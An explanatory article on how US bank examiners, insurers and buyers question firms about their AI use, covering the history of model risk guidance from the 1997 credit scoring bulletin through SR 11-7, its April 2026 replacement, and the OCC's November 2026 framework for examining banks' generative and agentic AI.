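# Supervisory examinations, insurer questionnaires and procurement checklists as informal AI governance

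## What these instruments are and why firms comply with them

Informal AI governance is the influence that regulators, insurers and customers have on how companies use artificial intelligence (AI) when no AI law tells those companies what to do. Much of that influence comes through three instruments. In a supervisory examination, a regulator uses its standing legal authority to inspect a licensed firm's records, staff and systems. In an underwriting questionnaire, an insurance applicant describes its risks and controls. In a procurement checklist, a buyer puts questions or conditions to a vendor before or in a contract. Regulators, insurers and buyers used these instruments long before they asked about AI, and they have added most of their AI questions to existing forms.

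"Informal" here means that no statute tells the firm how to control its AI. An examiner still has formal legal power to demand an answer, but the firm works out its controls for itself, guided by what the person asking seems to want.

### One question from each

The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance has a nine-section *Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire*, dated May 2026, for the insurers it examines. One yes-or-no question is whether the insurer maintains "a formal inventory of all AI systems and models" that make or support insurance decisions. An AI inventory is a list of a firm's AI systems, with the use, owner and risk level of each. Later in the form, the insurer must also list every AI platform it uses and name each application's function, model type, data and business owner.

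Bank examiners ask about AI more loosely, in writing and in conversation. Three people familiar with the examinations described them to Reuters, whose report The Daily Record ran as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They said the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve now ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask whether a bank has a "kill switch" for shutting a system down and who has the authority to use it. Because examinations are confidential, the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check how uniform the questions are.

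An insurer's question can be much narrower. Philadelphia Insurance Companies' *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Renewal Application* (2025), a form for technology firms renewing their cover against cyber losses and clients' claims of faulty work, includes the question "does the Applicant utilize Generative AI in producing original content?" The question appears below one about advertising ideas and logos, in a part for applicants who want media liability or software copyright cover, so only some applicants have a reason to answer it. The underwriter is presumably worried about infringement, since generative AI produces new text, images or code from patterns in existing work.

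On the buyer's side, the insurance trade body LOMA publishes a sample *Online AI Request and Review Form* (2025) for companies deciding whether staff may use an online AI tool. One item is "Is the tool available without AI?" The reviewer then places the tool on a grid by how far it takes over a decision (support, augmentation or automation) and how much impact the decision has. A sample is weaker evidence than a form in use, because LOMA's members may never have adopted it. Still, the item reflects an option particular to buyers, who can ask for the product without the AI.

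### Where the force comes from

The Wisconsin form cites the state statute that gives the regulator its power to examine insurers and a second statute that keeps the answers confidential. The regulator allows ten working days for a reply and warns that the answers may prompt more requests. A licensed firm cannot refuse to comply. At the end of the examination, the examiner records a confidential rating and written findings. For a bank, the most relevant finding here is the matter requiring attention (MRA), in which the examiner tells the board or management to fix a weakness.

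The questions have no force until someone with examination authority sends them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators write common tools, drafted a question set that states piloted in 2026. At a working-group meeting recorded in NAIC papers (2025), an industry participant asked whether the pilot would be mandatory. Commissioner Humphreys of Pennsylvania replied that the NAIC has no authority to bind states to it. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* therefore tells regulators to cite their own examination authority when they send the questions.

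An insurer has no right to inspect anybody, but it can refuse to cover an applicant. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), some insurers will not cover organisations with even limited exposure to AI. An insurer can also charge more, or withdraw a quote if the facts change before the policy starts, as Philadelphia reserves the right to do. It can also sell the policy with an exclusion, which is wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that removes cover for any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity".

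The harshest remedy is rescission, in which the insurer cancels a policy from its start because the application was materially false. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) requires the signature of a senior officer, such as the chief executive or general counsel, and has the applicant accept that any misrepresentation, omission or concealment is grounds for rescission. Admiral Insurance's *Admiral Technology Professional Liability Application and General Liability Application* has applicants agree that their answers are "material" to the insurer's decision, a point the insurer might otherwise have to argue. An applicant can therefore lose cover after a loss because of a false answer on the original application.

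A buyer's only power over a vendor is to withhold the contract. It sees only what the vendor agrees to show, and its leverage grows with the size of the purchase. Some of the pressure that buyers put on vendors comes from examiners. Reuters' sources described bank supervisors asking how banks make sure that AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards, and whether the bank has an exit plan if a vendor suffers a breach. Wisconsin asks insurers how they oversee vendors' use of AI and offers "Formal AI-related contract clauses / requirements" as one of the answers. To give a good answer, a bank or insurer has to question its vendors.

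### Law, guidance and private conditions

Four kinds of demand are easy to confuse. A legislature passes a statute, which binds everyone it covers. An agency writes a rule, or regulation, under powers granted by statute, generally after inviting public comment, and the rule binds as law. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published statement of good practice and is not itself binding. One example is the US banking agencies' 2026 guidance on model risk management, which is the practice of listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models a firm relies on. A private condition, such as a clause in an insurance policy or purchase contract, binds only the parties who agree to it, and a firm that dislikes it can look for another insurer or customer.

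Bankers and their regulators long disagreed about how much weight guidance carries in practice. In September 2018 five federal agencies issued a joint statement that guidance creates no enforceable obligations. Two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned for a formal rule, arguing that only a rule would hold future agency leaders to the statement's terms. Their argument was sound, because the statement was itself nonbinding. The OCC (2021) approved its version of the rule in January 2021, and the Fed followed in March. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), published by the American Bankers Association, the Fed granted much of what the two groups had requested.

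The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) makes two central promises. Examiners will not criticise a bank, through a matter requiring attention (MRA) or otherwise, for a "violation" of guidance or "non-compliance" with it, and the Fed will not bring an enforcement action on that ground. Examiners may still refer to guidance, in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct.

The bankers also asked the agencies to limit MRAs to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies refused, saying that examiners try to catch deficient practices before they become violations. The Fed traced its authority to do so to its "visitorial" powers to inspect and oversee banks, which the Supreme Court has treated as separate from the power to enforce the law. A criticism must still be specific about the practice and the harm it could cause. One commenter asked for a safe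 harbour that would make banks immune from criticism if they followed the examples in guidance. The Fed refused this too, because examiners must look at each bank's circumstances.

Suppose guidance recommends that someone independent of the developers test each important model, and a bank approves loans with an AI model that only its developers have tested. The rule bars an examiner from writing that the bank failed to comply with the guidance, but the examiner may write that nobody independent has tested the model, that this exposes the bank to bad loans, and that the guidance offers an example of sound testing. Either way, the bank has to have the model tested independently.

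One opponent of the rule complained that the difference between basing a criticism on guidance and merely referring to it is hard for "human beings to parse in practice", and feared that this would make examiners timid. The Fed denied that the distinction was unclear. The Fed seems right in principle, because an examiner who must name a harm has to think more than one who can cite a paragraph number. From the bank's perspective, though, the commenter is probably closer to the truth.

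Firms follow guidance that nobody can enforce largely because it is the best public evidence of what an examiner will consider sound, and the examiner can criticise the underlying practice even without the guidance. The Fed has noted that banks themselves sometimes request guidance, presumably because a known expectation is easier to meet than an unknown one. The same supervisor will also return, and may make other decisions about the firm. One commenter asked the Fed not to count supervisory criticisms against banks that apply to expand. The Fed replied that it judges each application on its merits, and did not promise to ignore the criticisms.

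Firms have little AI-specific guidance to follow. Reuters' sources said supervisors were relying on existing frameworks for model risk, vendor risk and consumer protection, and worried that anything written for AI would soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks anyway. In the meantime, examiners' questions can partly substitute for guidance. A bank that three examiners have asked about kill switches can infer that it should build one, even if the examiners were only gathering information.

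The federal agencies' rules don't cover state insurance regulators. Wisconsin's regulator set out its expectations for insurers' AI in a March 2025 bulletin, and its form includes "compliance with the bulletin" in the scope of the examination. A Fed examiner could not word a criticism in terms of compliance with a bulletin.

### Where AI legislation stands

Members of the US Congress have made major proposals to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but as of December 2026 none is law. These proposals concern the companies that build such models more than a regional bank deciding how to supervise a vendor's chatbot.

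States have done more. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that states had enacted hundreds over the preceding several years. The US Senate voted 99–1 that year to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and House Republican leaders were soon looking for another way to pass a ban. Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026) describes AI regulation in insurance as fragmented and state-driven. Some states, for instance, want health insurers that use AI in reviewing treatment to consider the patient's own clinical record rather than generalised data. So an insurer may face an AI statute in one state and only an examiner's questionnaire in another.

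### Which firms the instruments reach

Banks and insurers face the most pressure to comply, because a supervisor can always examine them again. Outside the United States, the European Central Bank has made banks' use of AI a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Vendors face this pressure indirectly, when they sell to a bank, an insurer or another large buyer that asks about AI.

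Insurers ask ordinary policyholders about AI less consistently. At-Bay's June 2026 cyber application has 31 numbered questions, on matters from encryption to the approval of wire transfers, but none on AI. At-Bay's longer *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 38 questions, and none of them is on AI either. Its *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) includes AI-generated content as one tick-box in a list of things an applicant's technology might do. In Britain, Sellers found in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that cyber insurers were starting to ask about AI but had not settled on a standard question.

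The instruments have little effect on a company that has no financial licence, buys insurance on a form without AI questions and sells directly to the public. A consumer app company with a few dozen staff could fit that description, and so could an AI developer in much of its business. The developer may answer long questionnaires when it sells to a bank, but nobody involved has authority to examine how it trained the model.

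### Two expectations about asking

One expectation is that asking firms about their practices will change them. To answer the inventory question truthfully, someone at the insurer has to check what each department is running, and may discover a tool that no one approved. Deadlines and an officer's signature add pressure to do this. A firm that must tell an examiner or underwriter that it lacks a basic control has a reason to install it before the next form arrives.

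The rival expectation is that firms will produce documents that satisfy whoever asks for them, while practice and risk stay the same. The checklist version of the NAIC supplement lists sixteen topics, including how an insurer evaluates harm to consumers and how it tests vendors' systems, with a column beside each headed "Document Name and Page #". An insurer could fill that column from a well-written policy that its staff have never read. The narrative version is harder to satisfy on paper because the regulator asks the insurer to discuss the testing it has performed and whether the testers were independent of the developers.

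If these questions change what firms do, a firm's inventory of AI systems should match the systems it uses, and its staff should have tried the kill switch at least once. Firms that sign an attestation, a statement that they have a control in place, should also suffer fewer or smaller losses than firms that cannot. That comparison could mislead, though, because a careful firm may have had the control and the smaller losses before anybody asked.

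## Where examiners' questions come from

The questions that US bank examiners ask about AI grew out of questions about credit scores. In May 1997 the OCC sent national banks a bulletin on credit scoring models, the formulas lenders use to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. Lenders had used such models for fifty years, and their use had grown greatly. In the previous few months, examiners had found banks misusing them. Some banks applied a model to products or regions for which nobody had checked it, and some let staff overrule the score too often. Some models used applicant characteristics that might be discriminatory.

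The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave examiners four tasks: find out whether a bank uses the models, warn it about the problems at other banks, review its policies and practices, and follow up on weaknesses. Supervisors who now ask banks to map their use of AI are starting with the first of these tasks.

A technical appendix gave examiners enough knowledge to ask more detailed questions. In one example, a model's developers expected 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but the bank now gets 30. That means it has about twice as many bad accounts at that score as it planned for. Developers often argue that such a model is still valid because applicants with higher scores still repay more reliably than those with lower scores. An examiner who has read the example will ask for actual default rates as well as evidence that the model ranks applicants correctly.

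The OCC announced that examiners would judge whether a bank's overrides were reasonable. Staff might override a score because of bank policy, because they knew something the model didn't, or on "gut feeling", and the OCC expected management to know how many overrides fell into each category and how those loans turned out. The OCC left each bank to set its own maximum rate, but some lenders heard that there was a universal one. In an undated exchange on BankersOnline, an advice site for bankers, a lender asked whether examiners look for discrimination once overrides pass 10%. The reply was that this was "more or less right", at least for the OCC, but that the figure appeared nowhere in the examination procedures and could change quickly. This is hearsay, but a lender who believed it had a reason to keep overrides below 10%, whether or not that improved its lending.

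### The 2011 guidance

The OCC published guidance on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, it and the Federal Reserve issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which shaped bank practice for the next fifteen years. Bankers know it by its Fed number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how far their assets could fall together. The agencies gave a different reason: banks were using models for more and more purposes, partly because of new capital rules.

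The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was quantitative. Methods with purely verbal output fell outside the definition, though a footnote asked banks to control such methods rigorously too.

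Model risk is the potential for harm when people rely on an inaccurate model or misuse an accurate one. A model that accurately predicts mortgage defaults could still mislead a bank that applies it to small businesses.

Developers should first state clearly what the model is for. They should document the theory behind it, compare it with alternatives, show that the data suit the purpose, and test it with extreme inputs to find where it stops working. If another model uses its output, they should test the effect on that model too. The agencies did not trust users to catch every mistake, because people are less likely to question a result that favours them.

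Validation means checking a model before and during its use, and it has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether the design and choice of variables make sense, and changes the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. Ongoing monitoring begins at launch. Staff check the data feeds and code, compare the model with a benchmark, and study how often people override it. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares predictions with what happened, often through a back-test on a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If too many results fall outside the expected range, the bank has to work out whether the model omits something important or the misses are chance.

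Banks should review each model at least once a year. When validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or allow it only under tight constraints. Vendor models need the same treatment, so a bank should get the vendor's test results, analyse how the product performs on its own customers, and plan for the vendor going out of business.

All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Challengers have better incentives if they work apart from the developers and if their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They need to know both the mathematics and the line of business. They also need influence, and the agencies suggested looking for evidence of it in cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or its use.

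Governance keeps these checks going. The board and senior management set up the system, and the board or its delegates should review the policies every year. Each model has an owner who answers for its use, and control staff have the authority to restrict it. Internal auditors assess whether the system works but do not redo the validation. One party keeps a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs and outputs, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates and what its limits are.

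### From a principle to a question

The agencies meant the 2011 guidance for supervisors as well as banks, but it contains no list of questions. Examiners got one ten years later in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet in the regulator's handbook for its staff. An examiner using the booklet starts by reading earlier findings, audit reports, policies and board minutes, and asks management what has changed since the last examination. The examiner then chooses from about thirty pages of procedures, since few examinations need all of them. A questionnaire follows, with columns for "Yes/no", "Document references" and "Comments". Finally, the examiner rates the bank's risks and its management of them, and drafts any MRAs.

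In 2011, for example, the agencies wrote that validators should generally be independent, with no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. The OCC turned this principle into a question about whether validators "have any responsibility for development or use of the model" or any stake in the result. It added questions for less clear-cut cases. If developers did some of the validation, did an independent person with the right knowledge review their work? Do validators have explicit authority to challenge developers? Does validators' pay depend on the quality of their validations?

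A bank might approve loans with an AI model whose validators report to the head of lending, who earns a bonus on loan volume. The bank might truthfully answer "no" to the main question, whether the validators built or use the model. But an examiner who asks about pay and authority will notice the conflict of interest, and can then ask for an example of a model that the bank changed or withdrew because a validator objected. The 2011 guidance supports that request, and a policy document can't satisfy it.

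The questionnaire is an imperfect tool even on this point. The OCC warned examiners that negative responses may indicate higher risk, but "no" is the reassuring answer to the question about validators' responsibility for the model. An examiner who only scanned for noes would mistake that answer for a sign of risk.

The 2021 questions also covered AI. One was whether a bank's risk ratings for models took account of "explainability for AI models", or how far people can understand why a model gives the answer it does. The OCC noted that some AI may meet the definition of a model. Whether or not it did, a bank's risk management was supposed to match the risk of the function the AI supported.

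### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the much shorter text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), without first asking for public comment. The same day, the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 credit scoring bulletin, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the examiners' booklet, which contained the questionnaire based on SR 11-7's principles.

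| Matter | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theories do not count |
| Review | Every model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from development and use | Challengers independent enough to stay objective |
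| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Policies | Annual review by the board or its delegates | Clear policies, with no set schedule |
| Vendors | Obtain evidence, validate the bank's own use, have a contingency plan | Understand and monitor the vendor's model; no explicit contingency plan |

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. The Fed and OCC set no such threshold in 2011, and the FDIC had used $1 billion since 2017. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the new figure comes from the OCC's cutoff for community banks. If so, it is more an administrative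 boundary than an estimate of where model risk begins.

The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The agencies' 2021 rules already barred examiners from criticising a bank for departing from guidance, so the statement about criticism adds little to the law. It may still matter in a meeting, because a banker can now point to it in the document the examiner is using.

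In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator worried that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

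Another footnote in the April guidance excludes generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers customers, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default. For excluded tools, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

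One argument for leaving these systems out is based on what happened to SR 11-7. The law firm Orrick reports in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the old guidance drove heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying it more prescriptively than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require annual validation. Guidance on generative AI might become similarly rigid, even though the systems change every few months. The writer in American Banker, who is otherwise critical, concedes that rigid use of SR 11-7 for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) was slowing careful deployment, and notes that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

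The writer complains that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners must still protect safety and soundness, so they will still ask how a bank monitors, tests and challenges its generative AI, and the bank has to guess what a good answer is. AI agents make this harder. SR 11-7 relied on named owners of individual models, but one agent's output can become another's input, so a mistake can spread through the whole process before any owner notices. The writer suggests bankers ask themselves whether they could name the person accountable for every AI agent in a critical business process without first making a phone call.

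The writer also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act covers which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can be a rule for that purpose without binding any bank. The writer therefore goes too far in inferring from the finding that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label.

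The critics are right that there is a gap, but SR 11-7 never fully covered generative AI. It covered methods with quantitative outputs, and a chatbot mostly produces prose. The clearest loss is coverage of language models that produce numbers, such as one that reads loan files and gives each a risk grade. SR 11-7 arguably covered such a system, but the new guidance excludes it because it is generative. In its booklet, the OCC had closed much of the remaining gap by asking banks for controls in proportion to risk, however they classified their AI, but it rescinded the booklet too.

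The agencies promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Nearly three months later, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It also described international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, so a bank operating in several countries may not be able to reuse one regulator's answer for another. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. State attorneys general were asking Congress to move in the opposite direction.

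### New sources of questions

Banks already had a list of questions from another part of the government, the Treasury Department, which released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026 along with a glossary called the AI Lexicon. A public-private group led by the Treasury developed both. The framework adapts a general one for managing AI risk in any industry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, describes NIST's version as mainly a set of principles and the financial version as operational. A bank gets a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI and a matrix of about 230 control objectives, which scale with its size, complexity and use of AI. Kuehner-Hebert (2026), in *New AI Risk Management Guides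 Can Help Community Banks*, describes the result as a maturity score that a bank can use to gauge whether its controls are adequate for the amount of AI it uses.

Banks can turn the framework's general principles, such as data quality, into questions for vendors. Anjelica Dortch of the community bankers' association ICBA gave Kuehner-Hebert examples. A bank could ask how the vendor trained the language model, what data it used, where the data came from and how old they are. For agents, Dortch would have banks ask how much access to allow. An agent might move $100 a month from a customer's checking account to savings, but should not be able to change the customer's address, email or password.

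Dortch's association took part in drafting the framework and has reason to speak well of it. No examiner has to use it, and the Treasury describes it as practical guidance. Krieg DeVault nevertheless expects regulators and auditors to treat it as a reference point, and Dortch regards examiners as an audience for the Lexicon, since many are still learning about the technology. A bank that fills in the questionnaire is partly preparing for an examiner who may have read the same document. As with the 10% rule for overrides, the bank is guessing what examiners will look for, but here it can read the text.

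In September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group published firmer guidance, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them presumably with far less than $30 billion in assets, so the states' questions can reach many of the banks for which the federal guidance is least relevant. Later that month Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had tools they could use without waiting for AI rules. The OCC (2026) has also issued an AI framework for its own examiners, with a component headed "Model Risk Management Extensions".

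## Examining a bank's use of AI

Bank examiners were asking about AI long before the OCC wrote a framework for examining it. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that some financial regulators had already run examinations focused on AI, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. One of the people who described the examinations to Reuters said that by June 2026 AI came up in every one.

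### What examiners wanted to know by June 2026

Supervisors worried most that an AI system might do or see more than the bank intended, Reuters' sources said in a report carried by The Daily Record. They asked whether a tool could reach data outside its authorised limits, and whether it could infer such data. Inference is harder to control than access, because an assistant that reads card payments could work out that a customer is seriously ill without being given a medical record.

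Banks had to show their guardrails, meaning the limits on how a model behaves and what data it can use. They also had to explain how people oversee the system and cover the points about kill switches and vendors described earlier. Kill switches, vendor standards and the mapping of AI in higher-risk work, including customer identity checks, appear in all three sources. Exit plans for a breach at a vendor appear in only one, so that question may have been less common.

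Examiners also wanted to know how banks were coping with Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. Cybersecurity experts thought it could exploit weaknesses in banks' ageing systems, a risk that banks face even if they use no AI.

According to the sources, supervisors were gathering information and had not begun to prescribe or restrict particular uses. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks and that the Fed should assess whether its guidance was "fit for the future". Banks may still find it hard to tell whether an examiner's question is a request for information or a criticism.

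### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Since that autumn, the US administration has officially used "Super Intelligence" (SI) for what statutes call artificial intelligence. The OCC's definition of SI includes the technologies' "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which would be hard to inspect, but in practice the framework covers ordinary business uses such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

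The framework mostly concerns generative and agentic AI, because the April 2026 guidance on model risk still covers other kinds. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
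| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls (in the loop or on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
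| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop watches the system work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank can choose between them based on what could go wrong, whether it could be undone and how many actions the system takes.

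Several components extend older ideas to systems that change often and can give different answers to the same question. The OCC considers some principles of model risk management useful for these systems, but lets the scope, frequency and independence of the work depend on how each system is used. Data governance also covers data that AI creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. A bank may consider how broad an agent's permissions are when assessing what an attacker could exploit. Its plans for failures may also cover outside agents, such as one a customer uses to deal with the bank.

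The OCC words most of this as things a bank "may" or "could" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves and says it has set no new expectations or enforceable standards. But Schroeder (2026) noted for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with this kind of guidance. That seems likely here too, since compliance officers who know what examiners will be reading have good reason to read it beforehand.

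The OCC says its examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and cannot require a bank to define a separate AI risk appetite (the amount of AI risk its board is willing to accept). If an AI system approves bad loans, that is credit risk, and if an agent pays the wrong supplier, that is operational risk. The bank should manage each through its existing framework.

This approach spares a small bank from building a second bureaucracy for AI, and it leaves the work with the people who understand lending or payments. But the bank can lose sight of its total AI risk. If its lending, fraud and customer service departments all rely on the same vendor's language model, a faulty update could disrupt all three at once, yet each department would have recorded only its own share of the risk. The OCC says the framework may help banks trace how a problem spreads between risk categories,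 but does not require them to add the risks up. Boards may still set an AI risk appetite, which Morrison Foerster lists among the things the OCC says they may do.

### Two tools and the OCC's tiers

In its new framework, the OCC bases risk on the possible consequences, how far the bank has handed over the decision, and how closely people oversee it. Banks and examiners have often treated complicated models as the risky ones, but the OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

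The table below applies the OCC's nine classification factors, as Morrison Foerster lists them, to a hypothetical bank with two AI tools. One is an agent that pays supplier invoices when they fall due, without anyone approving the individual payments. The other is a large language model that drafts memos, which staff read and edit before sending.

| Factor | Payments agent | Memo-drafting model |
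|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Money goes to the wrong place | A colleague gets a bad draft |
| Reversibility | Poor once the recipient has withdrawn the money | Staff delete the draft |
| Customer and financial impact | Direct | Indirect |
| Autonomy | Acts without approval | A person decides what to send |
| Data sensitivity | Account details | Possibly high, if staff paste in customer files |
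| Explainability | Anyone can read the rules | Nobody can fully trace why it wrote a sentence |
| Provenance | The bank's own code | A vendor's model, perhaps with undisclosed training data |
| Permission scope | Can send money | Can read documents and write text |
| Interdependencies | A bad invoice file leads to bad payments | Few, unless other systems use the memos |

The drafting model looks worse on explainability and provenance, and perhaps on data, so a bank that worried mainly about sophistication would put it in the higher tier. Under the OCC's approach, the payments agent belongs there because it moves money without human approval. The bank might require approval for payments above a certain amount, cap the daily total, have someone independent validate the agent, and test the shutdown procedure. The drafting model needs much less, although the bank should still control what staff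 paste into it.

Neither tool falls under the April guidance on model risk, because the drafting model is generative and the payments agent is agentic. The agent's rules are probably too simple to count as a model anyway. An examiner who began with the bank's model inventory could miss both tools.

The classification can also go out of date without any change in the technology. If loan officers start using the drafting model to summarise borrowers' finances, and then approve loans without checking the summaries, the model is influencing credit decisions. The OCC suggests that banks reassess a use when it changes materially, but someone has to notice the change and report it. Ranking by consequence is also difficult because a bank has to foresee a failure to judge how bad it would be, and sophisticated systems can fail in ways that are harder to foresee. This is presumably part of the reason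 explainability is a factor in the classification.

### The state supervisors' guide

The OCC's framework is for its own examiners, who supervise national banks. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) produced the September guide that Pape described, which includes questions, documents and risk tiers. The guide also covers generative AI, which federal agencies left out of their model risk guidance, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

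State regulators also license companies that are not banks. A second PYMNTS article, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026), describes them as starting to define AI oversight at financial technology firms as well as banks. A lender that operates through an app could therefore face examiners' questions about AI without holding a banking licence. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that by November the state agencies were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how firms document their use of it.

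A small bank can use a list of documents more easily than sixteen components full of "may" and "could", because the list shows what to have ready. But a list also makes it easier to write documents just to satisfy the examiner, which is a reason for examiners to treat the list as the start of their work.

### The examination in order

Most banks have an on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Nearly 200 more banks may become eligible for the longer cycle under a new interagency rule, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The OCC has full-time examiners at the largest banks and rotates them to keep them objective, according to an older OCC handbook. A vendor may update an AI product several times in 18 months, so an examiner at a smaller bank sees the system only occasionally, and most of the monitoring falls to the bank.

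An examination starts with scoping, when examiners decide what to look at. OCC's *Examinations* (2025) announced that from January 2026 the agency's community bank examiners would no longer have to perform activities that statutes and regulations do not require. They now concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners are therefore likely to look at a community bank's AI only if they think it matters enough, and they can judge only the systems the bank discloses. Some AI arrives in updates to ordinary software, without anyone at the bank choosing it. This helps explain why supervisors were asking banks to map their AI before asking much else.

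Before an examination begins, examiners send the bank a request letter listing what they want to see. For a bank that uses AI, the useful items include the inventory, the risk classification of each system, test results, vendor contracts and incident records. Examiners could also request a document, based on the OCC's component on permitted use, that describes what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what can start it, what data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the payments agent, this document might fit on one page.

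Examiners compare the bank's documents with each other as well as with good practice. An inventory might list the payments agent as an "assistant" although its permissions allow it to send money. A validation report might describe a version of the drafting model that the vendor has since replaced. A bank usually knows when an ordinary credit model has changed because its own staff changed it, but a vendor can update a hosted language model without the bank doing anything.

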